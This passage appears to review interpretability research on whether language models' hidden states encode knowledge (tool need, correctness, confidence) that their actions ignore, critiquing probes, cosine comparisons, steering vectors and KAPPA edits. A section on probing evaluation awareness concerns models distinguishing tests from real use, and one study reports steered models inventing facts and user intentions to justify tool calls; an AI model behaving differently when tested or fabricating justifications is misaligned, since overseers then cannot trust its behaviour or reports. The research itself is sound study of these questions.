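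Han and colleagues separated the name a model is about to write from its final answer by choosing moments when the two differ. They gave models puzzles with several candidates and asked them to write out their reasoning. In each correct solution, they found the first time the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one, and read the hidden state just before the wrong name. They then fitted the same kind of probe twice, once to predict the upcoming name and once to predict the final answer.

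| Model | Next name | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could easily read the next name, but they could hardly read the final answer until the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Two tokens afterwards it was back to 39%.

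A weak probe could also explain the low scores for the final answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to the Qwen states at a tenth of full strength and refitted the probe. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of this kind. However, the model might encode its answer in a form unlike the added vector.

Han and colleagues found the reverse order in a different setting. They let Qwen3-8B think through multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used a more flexible probe that drew on all the preceding text. They tested it at points where the next option letter was not the final answer. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0 points. The final answer was readable even before the model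 had mentioned any option.

The model, task, reading positions and probe all changed between the two settings, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Han and colleagues tried to match the conditions, but the probes for the next name didn't train properly on the puzzles. The successful probe also predicted the model's own answer, which is an action. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

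At the end of the prompt, the model is about to write its next word, so any probe at that position may be reading that word instead of knowledge. In Kazei's study, nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei passed the refusal probe's direction through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe seems to predict refusals largely by predicting how they start.

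Researchers can check whether a probe is just reading the upcoming first token by comparing only prompts that lead to the same one. For example, among questions the model starts answering directly, a probe for tool need should still rank hard questions above easy ones. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES, so the emitted word couldn't help the probe tell true conclusions from false ones, yet the probe separated them well. The model's scores for YES and NO did vary, so that result should also be compared with the margin baseline.

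### Directions tied to one wording

Even a probe that avoids these problems may work only for the prompt wording used to fit it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested this for evaluation awareness. Noël used the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use as the probe direction, and scored it by how well it separated other prompts.

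Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions fitted to separate halves of the tasks were almost identical when they came from the same pair of wordings, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. These figures use states averaged over the prompt. Using only the last token gave similar results, with 0.98 for the same pair and 0.35 for different pairs.

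The choice of wording could reverse a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between model size and the score, and changing only the wording for ordinary use made it −0.82. A correlation across four models is weak evidence, but each pair's trend was fairly consistent when Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test prompts.

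Cues in the text were a problem here too, since a classifier that only counted words separated the 400 test prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Noël also made meaningless directions by randomly swapping the labels within each matched pair of prompts. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that an earlier study had reported for four Qwen2.5 models. The scoring method took the best result from all layers and ignored its sign, so even a random direction could score well.

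Noël didn't test knowledge probes, which should be less vulnerable to part of this problem. To measure evaluation awareness, researchers deliberately word the two classes differently, so the probe's direction includes whatever else differs between the wordings. A probe for tool need uses the same template for questions that need the calculator and questions that don't, so the template can't separate the classes by itself. However, the direction that separates them may still change with the template.

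The split-half check suggested earlier wouldn't detect this, since Noël's directions passed it almost perfectly. The near-perpendicular directions that Cheng and colleagues found for tool need and tool calls therefore need another comparison. Researchers could fit the tool-need probe under several wordings and measure the angles between the resulting directions. If those angles are also large, the angle between the two original probes is weak evidence that knowing and acting are separate in the model.

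A direct test is to fit the probe on one set of prompts and use it unchanged on another. When Kazei transferred correctness probes between three sets of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common label, while the probes for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs. The Llama probe therefore found something more general, but the other two may have learned features of particular datasets.

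### Recall and truth

A probe may transfer well and still not detect whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. Asked to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of", a model may correctly recall Chicago. The same strong association can lead it to wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago. With an obscure person, the model may recall nothing and write a common city.

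They collected 12,293 prompts of this kind and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

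They then fitted classifiers to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The probe used the final-layer state at the last token, and the two baselines used the answer's probability and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Method (Llama 3 8B) | AUC for unassociated errors | AUC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
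| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe is good at detecting answers that the model produces without recalling anything about the subject, but page views are almost as good. It is much worse at detecting false answers that come from a strong association, with an AUC of 0.69. That is still better than chance and well above both baselines, so the state contains some information about truth or something related to it. For Mistral 7B, the AUCs for these two kinds of answer were 0.92 and 0.63.

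An overall score would hide this weakness. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so a probe with these two AUCs would have an AUC of about 0.89 across all errors. That share was higher for popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more often. It was about 29% in the most popular third of Cheang and colleagues' popularity scale.

A model may recall a popular misconception as readily as a fact, which may help explain why the tool-need probes did worse on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic. If the model then answers directly instead of searching, a probe may find no sign in its state that the answer is wrong. In that case, it would be a mistake to count the direct answer as a failure to act on knowledge.

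### Matching the control to the claim

These controls show what information a probe relies on, but testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden state. Every claim in the table also requires choosing the layer without using the test set, as described earlier.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Required control |
|---|---|---|
| The state predicts whether the model can answer | The question's date, length or template predicts it too | A classifier that sees only the question, and a probe score within each template or period |
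| The state contains the label in a readable form | The probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself | A linear probe, random labels on repeated items, and testing on new questions |
| The model has checked a conclusion against its premises | The conclusion sounds plausible or odd by itself | Removed or swapped premises, and false conclusions that use the same words |
| The state predicts whether a written answer is correct | Visible features of the answer, or a label based on them | A classifier on those features, and grading that doesn't depend on keywords |
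| The state contains the correct answer when the model gives another | The probe detects the planned answer and reverses it | More than two options, and a probe fitted on honest answers and tested on concealed ones |
| The model has settled on its final answer | The probe detects the next word | The same probe fitted to the next word, and comparisons among prompts with the same first token |
| A direction represents a general concept | The direction depends on one prompt wording | Several wordings, tests on new datasets, and directions from randomly swapped labels |
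| The state shows whether an answer is true | The state shows whether the model is recalling something | Separate scores for errors with and without a strong association, and a popularity baseline |

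## Whether the knowledge direction drives the action

A knowledge probe that passes all these controls shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model might not use it. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs that the model does use it by comparing the directions of their two probes, one for whether the model needs a tool and one for whether it will call the tool. They reasoned that if a model acted directly on its assessment of tool need, the two directions should align wherever both probes work.

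The comparison used the cosine of the two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the cosine was fairly high over a sizeable range of layers and tokens, but it was small in the late layers at the last token. The other models had similarly small values there, as did all the models on TruthfulQA. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine at the last token of the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

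Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two signals diverge at the position that produces the next token, and they offer this as an explanation of why models don't act on what they encode. But the labels alone make a weak relationship likely. On arithmetic, the MCC between Qwen3-8B's need for the calculator and its calls is 0.22, so the yes/no predictions of two perfect probes would also correlate at only 0.22. A small cosine may therefore just reflect the mismatch in the model's behaviour. The labels can't explain the drop in cosine between the middle and late layers, because they are the same at every layer, but the way cosines behave in hidden states might.

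### Perpendicular directions can give similar scores

Two probes give related scores if they tend to rise and fall together across questions. Let the scores be *s*₁ = *w*₁·*h* and *s*₂ = *w*₂·*h*, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying out the two weighted sums gives one term for every pair of coordinates, and each term is the product of two weights and the covariance of the two coordinates. Adding up the terms gives

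Cov(*s*₁, *s*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂.

The cosine uses *w*₁ᵀ*w*₂ instead, which leaves out Σ. The two measures are sure to agree only if the states vary equally in every direction.

Suppose a state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and two probes have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are perpendicular because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Their scores have a covariance of 9 − 1 = 8 and a variance of 10 each, so the correlation is 0.8. Both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate because it varies more, so the probes rank the questions in much the same order, which can't be seen from the angle alone.

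Correlating the two probes' scores on held-out questions would avoid this problem and require no new runs of the model. But a correlation would not show that the model uses the knowledge direction to choose its action, since both scores could depend on the length of the expression.

### How fitting changes the angle

The cosine also depends on the units of the coordinates. In the example, dividing the first coordinate by its standard deviation of 3 turns the directions into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Every prediction stays the same, but the cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. Researchers who report an angle should therefore state whether they standardised the hidden states and, if so, whether they converted the directions back.

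The penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Sadeghi and Becker's formula, (Σ + *cI*)⁻¹Δ, makes this easy to calculate. Δ is the difference between the class means, and a larger *c* means a stronger penalty. In an example with the same within-class variances of 9 and 1, Δ is (3, 1) for tool need and (3, −1) for the tool call.

| *c* | Tool-need direction | Tool-call direction | Cosine | Correlation of scores within a class |
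|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Very large | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The same data can give a strongly negative, zero or strongly positive cosine, depending on the penalty. In the first row, the scores are uncorrelated even though the directions are far from perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues fitted their probes by gradient descent without a penalty, but the length of training has a similar effect because the weights grow gradually from their starting values.

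Noise also pushes cosines towards zero. In *d* dimensions, the cosine between a random unit vector and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which is 0.011 for Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192-dimensional hidden states. The values of −0.018 and 0.026 are 1.6 and 2.4 standard deviations from zero, so they are close to what two unrelated directions would give. Averaged over layers 61 to 80, the cosines were −0.041 and 0.078, which are further from zero but still small.

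A cosine near zero may mean that the true directions are perpendicular, or that both estimates are mostly noise. The split-half check described earlier can help to separate these explanations. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the cosines between two versions of each probe, fitted to separate halves of the training data, then

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*r*₁*r*₂),

provided that the noise in the two probes is independent. If both *r*₁ and *r*₂ were 0.1, a measured cosine of 0.026 would correspond to a true cosine of 0.26. Such low values of *r* are plausible for TruthfulQA, which provided only about 570 training questions.

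### A cosine of 0.26 can be enough

A true cosine of 0.26 would still look small, since it corresponds to an angle of 75 degrees. Villuri and colleagues found an angle of that size in a model that used the information very well. They compared the readout direction *u* with Δμ, the difference between the average states for true and false conclusions. The cosine rose with model size, from 0.19 to 0.26. Cheng and colleagues compared different vectors, both of which came from fitted probes.

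They then measured how far apart the true and false conclusions were along each direction, by dividing the distance between the class means by the standard deviation within a class. For the readout direction this is

*d*′ = *u*·Δμ / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u*).

In Qwen3-0.6B, *d*′ was 1.72 along the readout direction and 2.28 along the best probe direction. In Qwen3-4B, it was 3.74 along both. The larger model's output therefore separated the two classes as well as the probe did, despite the 75-degree angle.

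For example, suppose the class means differ by 1 along the readout direction and by 3.7 at right angles to it. The cosine between the readout direction and the difference in means is then 1/√(1 + 3.7²) = 0.26. If the states in each class vary along the readout direction with a standard deviation of 0.27, the class means are 3.7 standard deviations apart in that direction. The readout can therefore separate the classes well, even though most of the difference between them is at right angles to it. A cosine of 0.26 is also far from chance, since it is 13 times the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in 2,560 dimensions.

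At the final layer, the margin is *u*·*h*, so moving a normalised final state by Δμ changes the margin by exactly *u*·Δμ. Cheng and colleagues' cosines don't measure this causal effect because their action direction is a statistical fit to behaviour, which may differ from the readout direction. They could take the dot product of the average difference in final states between "needed" and "unneeded" questions and the readout direction for the tool token versus its closest rival, to see how much that difference changes the margin.

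### Swapping the output matrix

Another way to test the last step is to keep the hidden state and change the output matrix. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their readout swap takes the final hidden state from one checkpoint and computes the logits with the output matrix of another. The hidden state is unchanged, so any change in the answer comes from the matrix.

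Comparing the ordinary outputs of two checkpoints can't separate these causes. If training changes the state by Δ*h* and a token's output vector by Δ*w*, the token's logit changes by

Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

Replacing a model's output matrix while keeping its hidden states fixed isolates the effect of the readout. One test did this with hidden states from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state favours "is" with the output matrix from that step but "are" with the matrix from the end of training. Across the sentences in this test, the swap raised the share of correct choices between the singular and plural verb from 80.0% to 92.5%.

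He and colleagues then rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. Accuracy fell to 56.6%, even though a rotation preserves the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them. The improvement therefore came from how the final matrix was oriented relative to the hidden states, not from a better arrangement of the token vectors relative to one another. On ordinary Wikipedia text, swapping in the step-1,000 matrix also improved next-word predictions from the hidden states at steps 256 and 512, but there a later matrix still did better after the rotation.

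Some of the information was inaccessible to every matrix in the sweep. At step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear probe could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's own matrix was still at chance, as was the best matrix from any other intermediate checkpoint. He and colleagues also trained four small models, including three that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. The faster the matrix learned, the sooner the model's output caught up with a probe, though changing the learning rate also changed the hidden states.

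This lag mostly disappears early in training. After that, each checkpoint's state works best with the output matrix from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one, so a lag in the output matrix probably doesn't explain the tool calls of a finished model such as Qwen3-8B. Swapping output matrices between the base and instruction-trained versions of a finished model would test whether instruction training changed how the output uses the same state.

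### Moving the action direction

Geometry and readout swaps cover only the final step. To test whether earlier layers use a direction, researchers add a vector to the hidden state while the model runs, which they call steering. If *v* is the vector and α its strength, the logit margin changes by approximately

Δ*m* ≈ α *g*·*v*,

where *g* is the gradient, which records how strongly the margin responds to each coordinate of that state. At the normalised final state, *g* is the readout direction. In earlier layers it depends on all the later computation and varies between prompts, so researchers have to measure the effect.

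Cheng and colleagues steered along the direction of their action probe. They used only questions where the model's action conflicted with the label. They steered towards a call when the model had missed one and away from a call when it had made an unnecessary one.

| Model and dataset | Needless calls stopped | Missed calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 94.5% | 100.0% |
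| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 97.0% | 66.2% |

They tried several strengths before getting these results and report no comparison with random directions. The missing comparison matters more for the stopped calls, because any disturbance strong enough to move the tool token out of first place would stop a call. A random disturbance is much less likely to induce a call, because the tool token has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. The induced calls are therefore better evidence that this particular direction affects the action.

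Steering the action component can't show whether knowledge affects the action. Suppose the state has a knowledge component *k* and an action component *a*, and the margin is *m* = *a* + β*k*. Knowledge influences the action if β is 1 but not if β is 0. Increasing *a* by 2 raises the margin by 2 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal β. Increasing *k* by 2 raises the margin by 2 if β is 1 and leaves it unchanged if β is 0.

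Cheng and colleagues chose not to steer along the knowledge probe's direction because no output faithfully shows what a model has recognised internally. Without such an output, it would be hard to check whether steering changed the model's assessment. But steering could still test whether the direction influences tool calls, because the tool call and its margin are observable.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered with an action vector. This vector is the average state before reasoning on prompts where the model called a tool, minus the average on prompts where it didn't. At the strongest settings, steering with it changed 11% to 79% of the actions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the vector was added or subtracted. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning than without it. On When2Call, for example, the vector induced calls for 62% of prompts with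 reasoning and 29% without.

If their formula is taken literally, adding the vector once would move the average no-call state to the average call state, but they added it up to 12 times, and up to 30 times for one combination of model and benchmark. When they added it four times, Qwen3-4B changed at most 16% of its actions in reasoning mode. Moving a state well beyond the usual difference between call and no-call states can reveal a way to control the model that plays little part in its ordinary decisions. They also applied the vector to the prompt and throughout generation, so the changed actions don't show that the state at the end of the prompt was responsible.

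The paper's control was a true/false direction from an unrelated task, with activations of similar size, and it changed none of the actions. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, although one unrelated direction can't show how much the effect varies between directions. The paper describes adding the control vector during generation, so it may not have acted on the prompt as the main vector did.

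The reasoning that followed also suggests that the vector changed the action rather than the model's assessment of the task. Two other language models classified how steering had changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning on When2Call, and they agreed on 58 of the prompts where steering had induced a call. In 53 of these, they judged that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another case, the user asked for a song, but the model's only tool was a volume control. The steered model still recognised that the tool adjusted the volume, but called it to set the volume to 100.

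### Steering confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, study something closer to knowledge, a model's confidence in its answer. They asked models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers and no option to decline. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence. When they repeated the questions with declining as a fifth option, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, mostly on questions where its earlier confidence had been low.

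GPT-4o's confidence on a single run explained these decisions much better than difficulty, measured as its success rate over 20 runs with the answers in different orders. The pseudo-*R*², a measure of how well a model fits yes/no outcomes, was 0.106 for confidence and 0.019 for difficulty. The difficulty measure is close to the success-based labels used for tool need.

For the causal test, they used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states are accessible. They selected questions that the model had answered correctly when it could have declined, and for each one subtracted the probability of declining from the probability of the best answer. They then computed the average state at the last prompt token for 25 questions where this difference was large and for 25 where it was small. The steering vector was the difference between those two averages.

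Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of a separate set of 500 questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. General disruption is an unlikely explanation, because the added vector was at most 6% of the state's typical length and its two signs had opposite effects. However, a random vector's two signs can also have opposite effects, and the main text compares the results with unsteered runs rather than with random vectors.

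The experiment shows convincingly that this vector influences whether Gemma answers, but less clearly that it represents knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by the difference between the probabilities of answering and declining, which is an action margin. Gemma's answers to the questions used to build the vector were also all correct, so at best the vector contrasts answers that Gemma knows firmly with correct guesses, not right answers with wrong ones.

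The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate variable, to find out how the steering worked. About 67% of the effect passed through a shift of probability from declining to the best answer, and 26% through a change in how confidence translated into declining. They interpret this to mean that steering acts mainly on confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged.

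However, the first variable is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma decoded greedily, so it declined when declining was more probable than any answer. The shift in probability is therefore the change in the action margin, and any vector that changes the choice between answering and declining must change that margin. As a result, the analysis can't distinguish a change in confidence from a direct effect on the action.

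On this task, Gemma had little knowledge of its own correctness to act on. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, it answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered the opposite way, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering didn't change which answer it preferred, it would have been right on about 51% of the questions it answered only under the second condition, so the questions it gave up first were only slightly more likely to be ones it would get wrong. In a separate analysis, Gemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.62, and a probe at the last prompt token reached 0.59.

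Building the vector from the first round, in which Gemma couldn't decline, would remove the direct link to the action. Kumaran and colleagues used the second round because steering vectors tend to work best in the context that produced them. Researchers could build both vectors and compare their effects at the same length. If the first-round vector also changed how often Gemma declined, the case that confidence drives the decision would be much stronger.

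### Good probes can be poor steering vectors

The missing test is to steer along the knowledge direction, but using the knowledge probe's weights as the steering vector could give a misleading result. A probe may give weight to a coordinate only because it helps cancel noise. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation within each class is 0.8. The best probe direction is then (1, −0.8). Subtracting part of the second coordinate removes noise the two share, which raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.88.

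Adding (1, −0.8) to a state would also lower the second coordinate, where true and false statements don't differ. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), would change only the first coordinate, which distinguishes them. The two directions serve different purposes but are related, since multiplying the best probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the states gives the direction of the difference of means.

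To test whether this matters, Sadeghi and Becker used each direction in their series, from the covariance-corrected probe to the plain difference of means, to classify texts and to steer their three models. A longer vector usually has a larger effect, so they compared the directions at the same side effect, measured as the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over unrelated sentences.

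In every model, the best steering direction for both truthfulness and sentiment was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. This also held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the same kind of text was used for fitting and steering.

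Probing and steering also differed when Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive under the criteria set in advance.

If steering with a probe's weights has no effect, the model may still use the information through a different direction. Researchers should therefore also steer with the difference of means before concluding that knowledge has no influence. But an effect from that steering can be wrongly attributed to knowledge, because the difference of means can include anything else that differs between the classes, such as the planned action.

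### Testing the knowledge direction

The following test for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic would address these problems:

1. Within the training questions, separate those where the model called the calculator from those where it answered directly. In each group, subtract the average state for "unneeded" questions from the average for "needed" ones, then average the two differences. Because every comparison is between questions with the same action, the vector doesn't include the average difference between calling and answering.
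2. Add the vector at the prompt end in one layer, on held-out questions. Try several strengths, including negative ones, and stay close to the natural difference between the two groups.
3. Measure the change in the logit margin as well as the share of changed actions. Divide the average change by the standard deviation of the unsteered margins so that layers and models are comparable.
4. Repeat the test with many random vectors of the same length, the action vector scaled to that length, and vectors made by shuffling the "needed" and "unneeded" labels within each action.
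5. Check that the intervention changes the score of a knowledge probe in a later layer.

Measuring the margin matters because the direction may have a large effect without changing the action. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B's margins averaged 4.6 standard deviations above the point where it switches answers, so lowering them by two standard deviations would leave most answers at YES. A researcher who counted only changed answers might conclude that the direction had no effect.

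Random vectors are a weak baseline. At the final state of a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has 1/64 of the effect of an equally long vector along the readout direction. A vector with a cosine of just 0.26 to the readout direction would therefore have about 17 times the typical random effect. A direction that beats random vectors has some influence on the action, but that influence may not come from knowledge. Vectors for the length of the expression and the type of calculation would be stricter baselines, since both could affect the margin without any assessment of what the model can do.

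If the knowledge vector raises the margin more than all of these comparisons, the model probably uses something specific to tool need. If the knowledge vector has no effect but the action vector does, and the later probe detects the change in knowledge, this is good evidence that the information doesn't influence the action at that layer. If neither vector has an effect, the intervention was probably too weak or in the wrong place.

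Adding the same vector to every question also doesn't show whether differences in knowledge between questions cause differences in action. If the gradient is similar across prompts, all the margins shift by about the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. To test whether those differences matter, researchers can replace each state's component along the knowledge direction with its average over all questions. If the model normally relies on this component, the margin's AUC for tool need should fall.

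He and colleagues used this kind of removal, with matched controls, on an output matrix they had rebuilt from learned components. They used half the sentences to find the eight components that contributed most to the choice between singular and plural verbs, and tested them on the other half. Removing the eight lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 48.7%. Accuracy was 93.1% when they instead removed random components of similar size and activity, and 93.8% when they kept only the eight. The experiment changed the output matrix, but the same comparison would work for directions in a hidden state.

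Researchers can also swap information between individual inputs instead of removing it. Peng and Nuchged did this with pairs of speech recordings and found that the information a probe could read outside the readout directions had little influence on the answer.

Sadeghi and Becker come closest to steering a knowledge direction at the end of the prompt. They asked three models factual questions and allowed them to reply that they didn't know. They then steered with the difference in average state between questions where none of six answers was correct and questions where at least one was, holding the side effect fixed. Their design included a comparison with random directions.

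On questions where all six of the model's answers were wrong, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points if the answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points if the model kept giving the same one. A uniform push towards declining would produce this pattern, because a model whose answers vary is probably closer to declining already. Steering also rarely corrected a wrong answer when one of the model's other attempts was right, so it mostly affected whether the model answered, rather than which answer it gave.

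Part of the vector's effect may come from a representation of declining to answer rather than of not knowing, because the "unknown" group could include questions that the models declined to answer. Building the vector only from questions that the model tried to answer, by comparing those it got right with those it got wrong, would remove most of this overlap. If the new vector still made the model decline more often than matched random vectors did, that would be much better evidence that the model acts on a representation of what it doesn't know.

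## Making the action follow the knowledge

If the information in a model's hidden state has too little influence on its action, developers can override the first token, edit the hidden state, or train the model. Overriding requires control over decoding, editing requires access to the model's computation, and training changes its parameters. When the logit margin already ranks the cases well, a new threshold or a few worked examples may be enough, as with Qwen3-0.6B on logic.

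### Letting the probe choose the first token

Cheng and colleagues tested the simplest override on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before the model replies, a probe uses its hidden state to predict whether a tool is needed. If the probe predicts that one is, the software forces the model to emit the token that opens a tool call. Otherwise, the software blocks that token and the model answers directly.

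The table gives the share of held-out questions where the action conflicted with the label. The last column shows what that share would be for a model that never called the tool, calculated from the counts for the full datasets.

| Model and dataset | Original mismatch | Probe-guided | Never calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.58% | 9.42% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.49% | 19.92% | 26.3% |
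| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.83% | 14.75% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.66% | 15.85% | 27.9% |

Because the action now equals the probe's prediction, the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. The experiment therefore measures how well the probe predicts whether new questions need a tool, and it would give the same numbers whether or not the model itself used that information.

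Never calling the calculator would achieve about 27 of the 32 percentage points of improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic without a probe, because most of this model's mismatches are needless calls. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, never calling would be slightly worse than the model's own behaviour, so the whole improvement comes from the probe's ability to distinguish questions that need the calculator from those that don't. On TruthfulQA, the probe beats never calling by about 6 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, but each probe-guided rate is uncertain by roughly 5 points either way because there are only about 245 test questions. Always calling would be much worse in all four cases, with mismatch rates of 59% to 86%.

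A lower mismatch rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, and Cheng and colleagues don't report answer accuracy. Qwen3-8B missed a necessary call on only 140 of the 4,000 arithmetic questions. Even if it got all 140 wrong without the calculator and right with it, adding those calls would raise accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. Stopping the needless calls mainly saves time. On TruthfulQA, the label doesn't show whether a search would help, and a forced search could return the same misconception.

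Forcing the token also makes the model continue a call it would not have started. The model still has to write the arguments, and it may write bad ones. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw something similar when they steered a model into calling tools and it invented values for the arguments.

The override can account for how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the model needs the tool. Calling the tool has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) times the loss from a needless call, and answering directly has an expected loss of *p* times the loss from a missed call. If a missed call is five times as bad as a needless one, the system should call the tool whenever *p* is above 1/6. This only works if the probe's probabilities are accurate, and a probe fitted without regularization tends to give probabilities that are too extreme.

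### The smallest edit that changes the choice

Park and colleagues' KAPPA method edits the hidden state so that the model's own later layers produce the choice, whereas an override replaces the model's decision. KAPPA uses the same knowledge and action probes as their comparison of multiple-choice answers. Each probe scores every option, and the method looks for the smallest edit that makes the action scores equal the knowledge scores.

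Let the columns of a matrix *P* be the action probe's weight vectors, one for each option. Let *r* be the list of knowledge scores minus the list of action scores, including any biases. The edit δ has to change the action scores by exactly *r*, so

*P*ᵀδ = *r*.

Any part of δ at right angles to every column of *P* would leave the action scores unchanged and only make the edit longer. The shortest δ is therefore a weighted sum of the columns, δ = *Pc*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *P*ᵀ*Pc* = *r*, and therefore

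δ = *P*(*P*ᵀ*P*)⁻¹*r*.

The inverse exists as long as no column of *P* is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose the state is (1, 1, 3) and the options are A and B. The action vectors are (2, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B, which give scores of 2 and 1, so the model is about to choose A. The knowledge vectors are (0, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1) for B, which give scores of 1 and 3, so B scores higher on the knowledge probe. To match the knowledge scores, the action score for A has to fall by 1 and the score for B has to rise by 2. The formula gives δ = (−0.5, 2, 0), and the new state (0.5, 3, 3) has action scores of 1 and 3.

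This edit has a length of 2.06. A shorter one would produce the same choice probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the scores. Changing the difference from 1 in favour of A to 2 in favour of B takes an edit of (−1.2, 0.6, 0), with a length of 1.34. The KAPPA edit also raises the knowledge score for A from 1 to 3, since both probes use the second coordinate. The knowledge probe would no longer favour B if applied to the edited state, so KAPPA has to apply the probe before making the edit.

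In their main results, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when editing one layer and by 10 when editing three or six, instead of matching them exactly. In the example, a factor of 30 sets targets of 30 and 90 and needs an edit of length 90, which is 44 times as long. The edit is still the smallest that reaches its targets, but those targets are far larger than the knowledge probe's scores. Park and colleagues also repeated the edit at every token the model generated.

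| Model and dataset | Original accuracy | 1 layer | 3 layers | 6 layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 60.6% | 61.9% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 84.1% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 47.8% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 67.8% | 73.5% | 65.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 73.8% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
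| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 34.9% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

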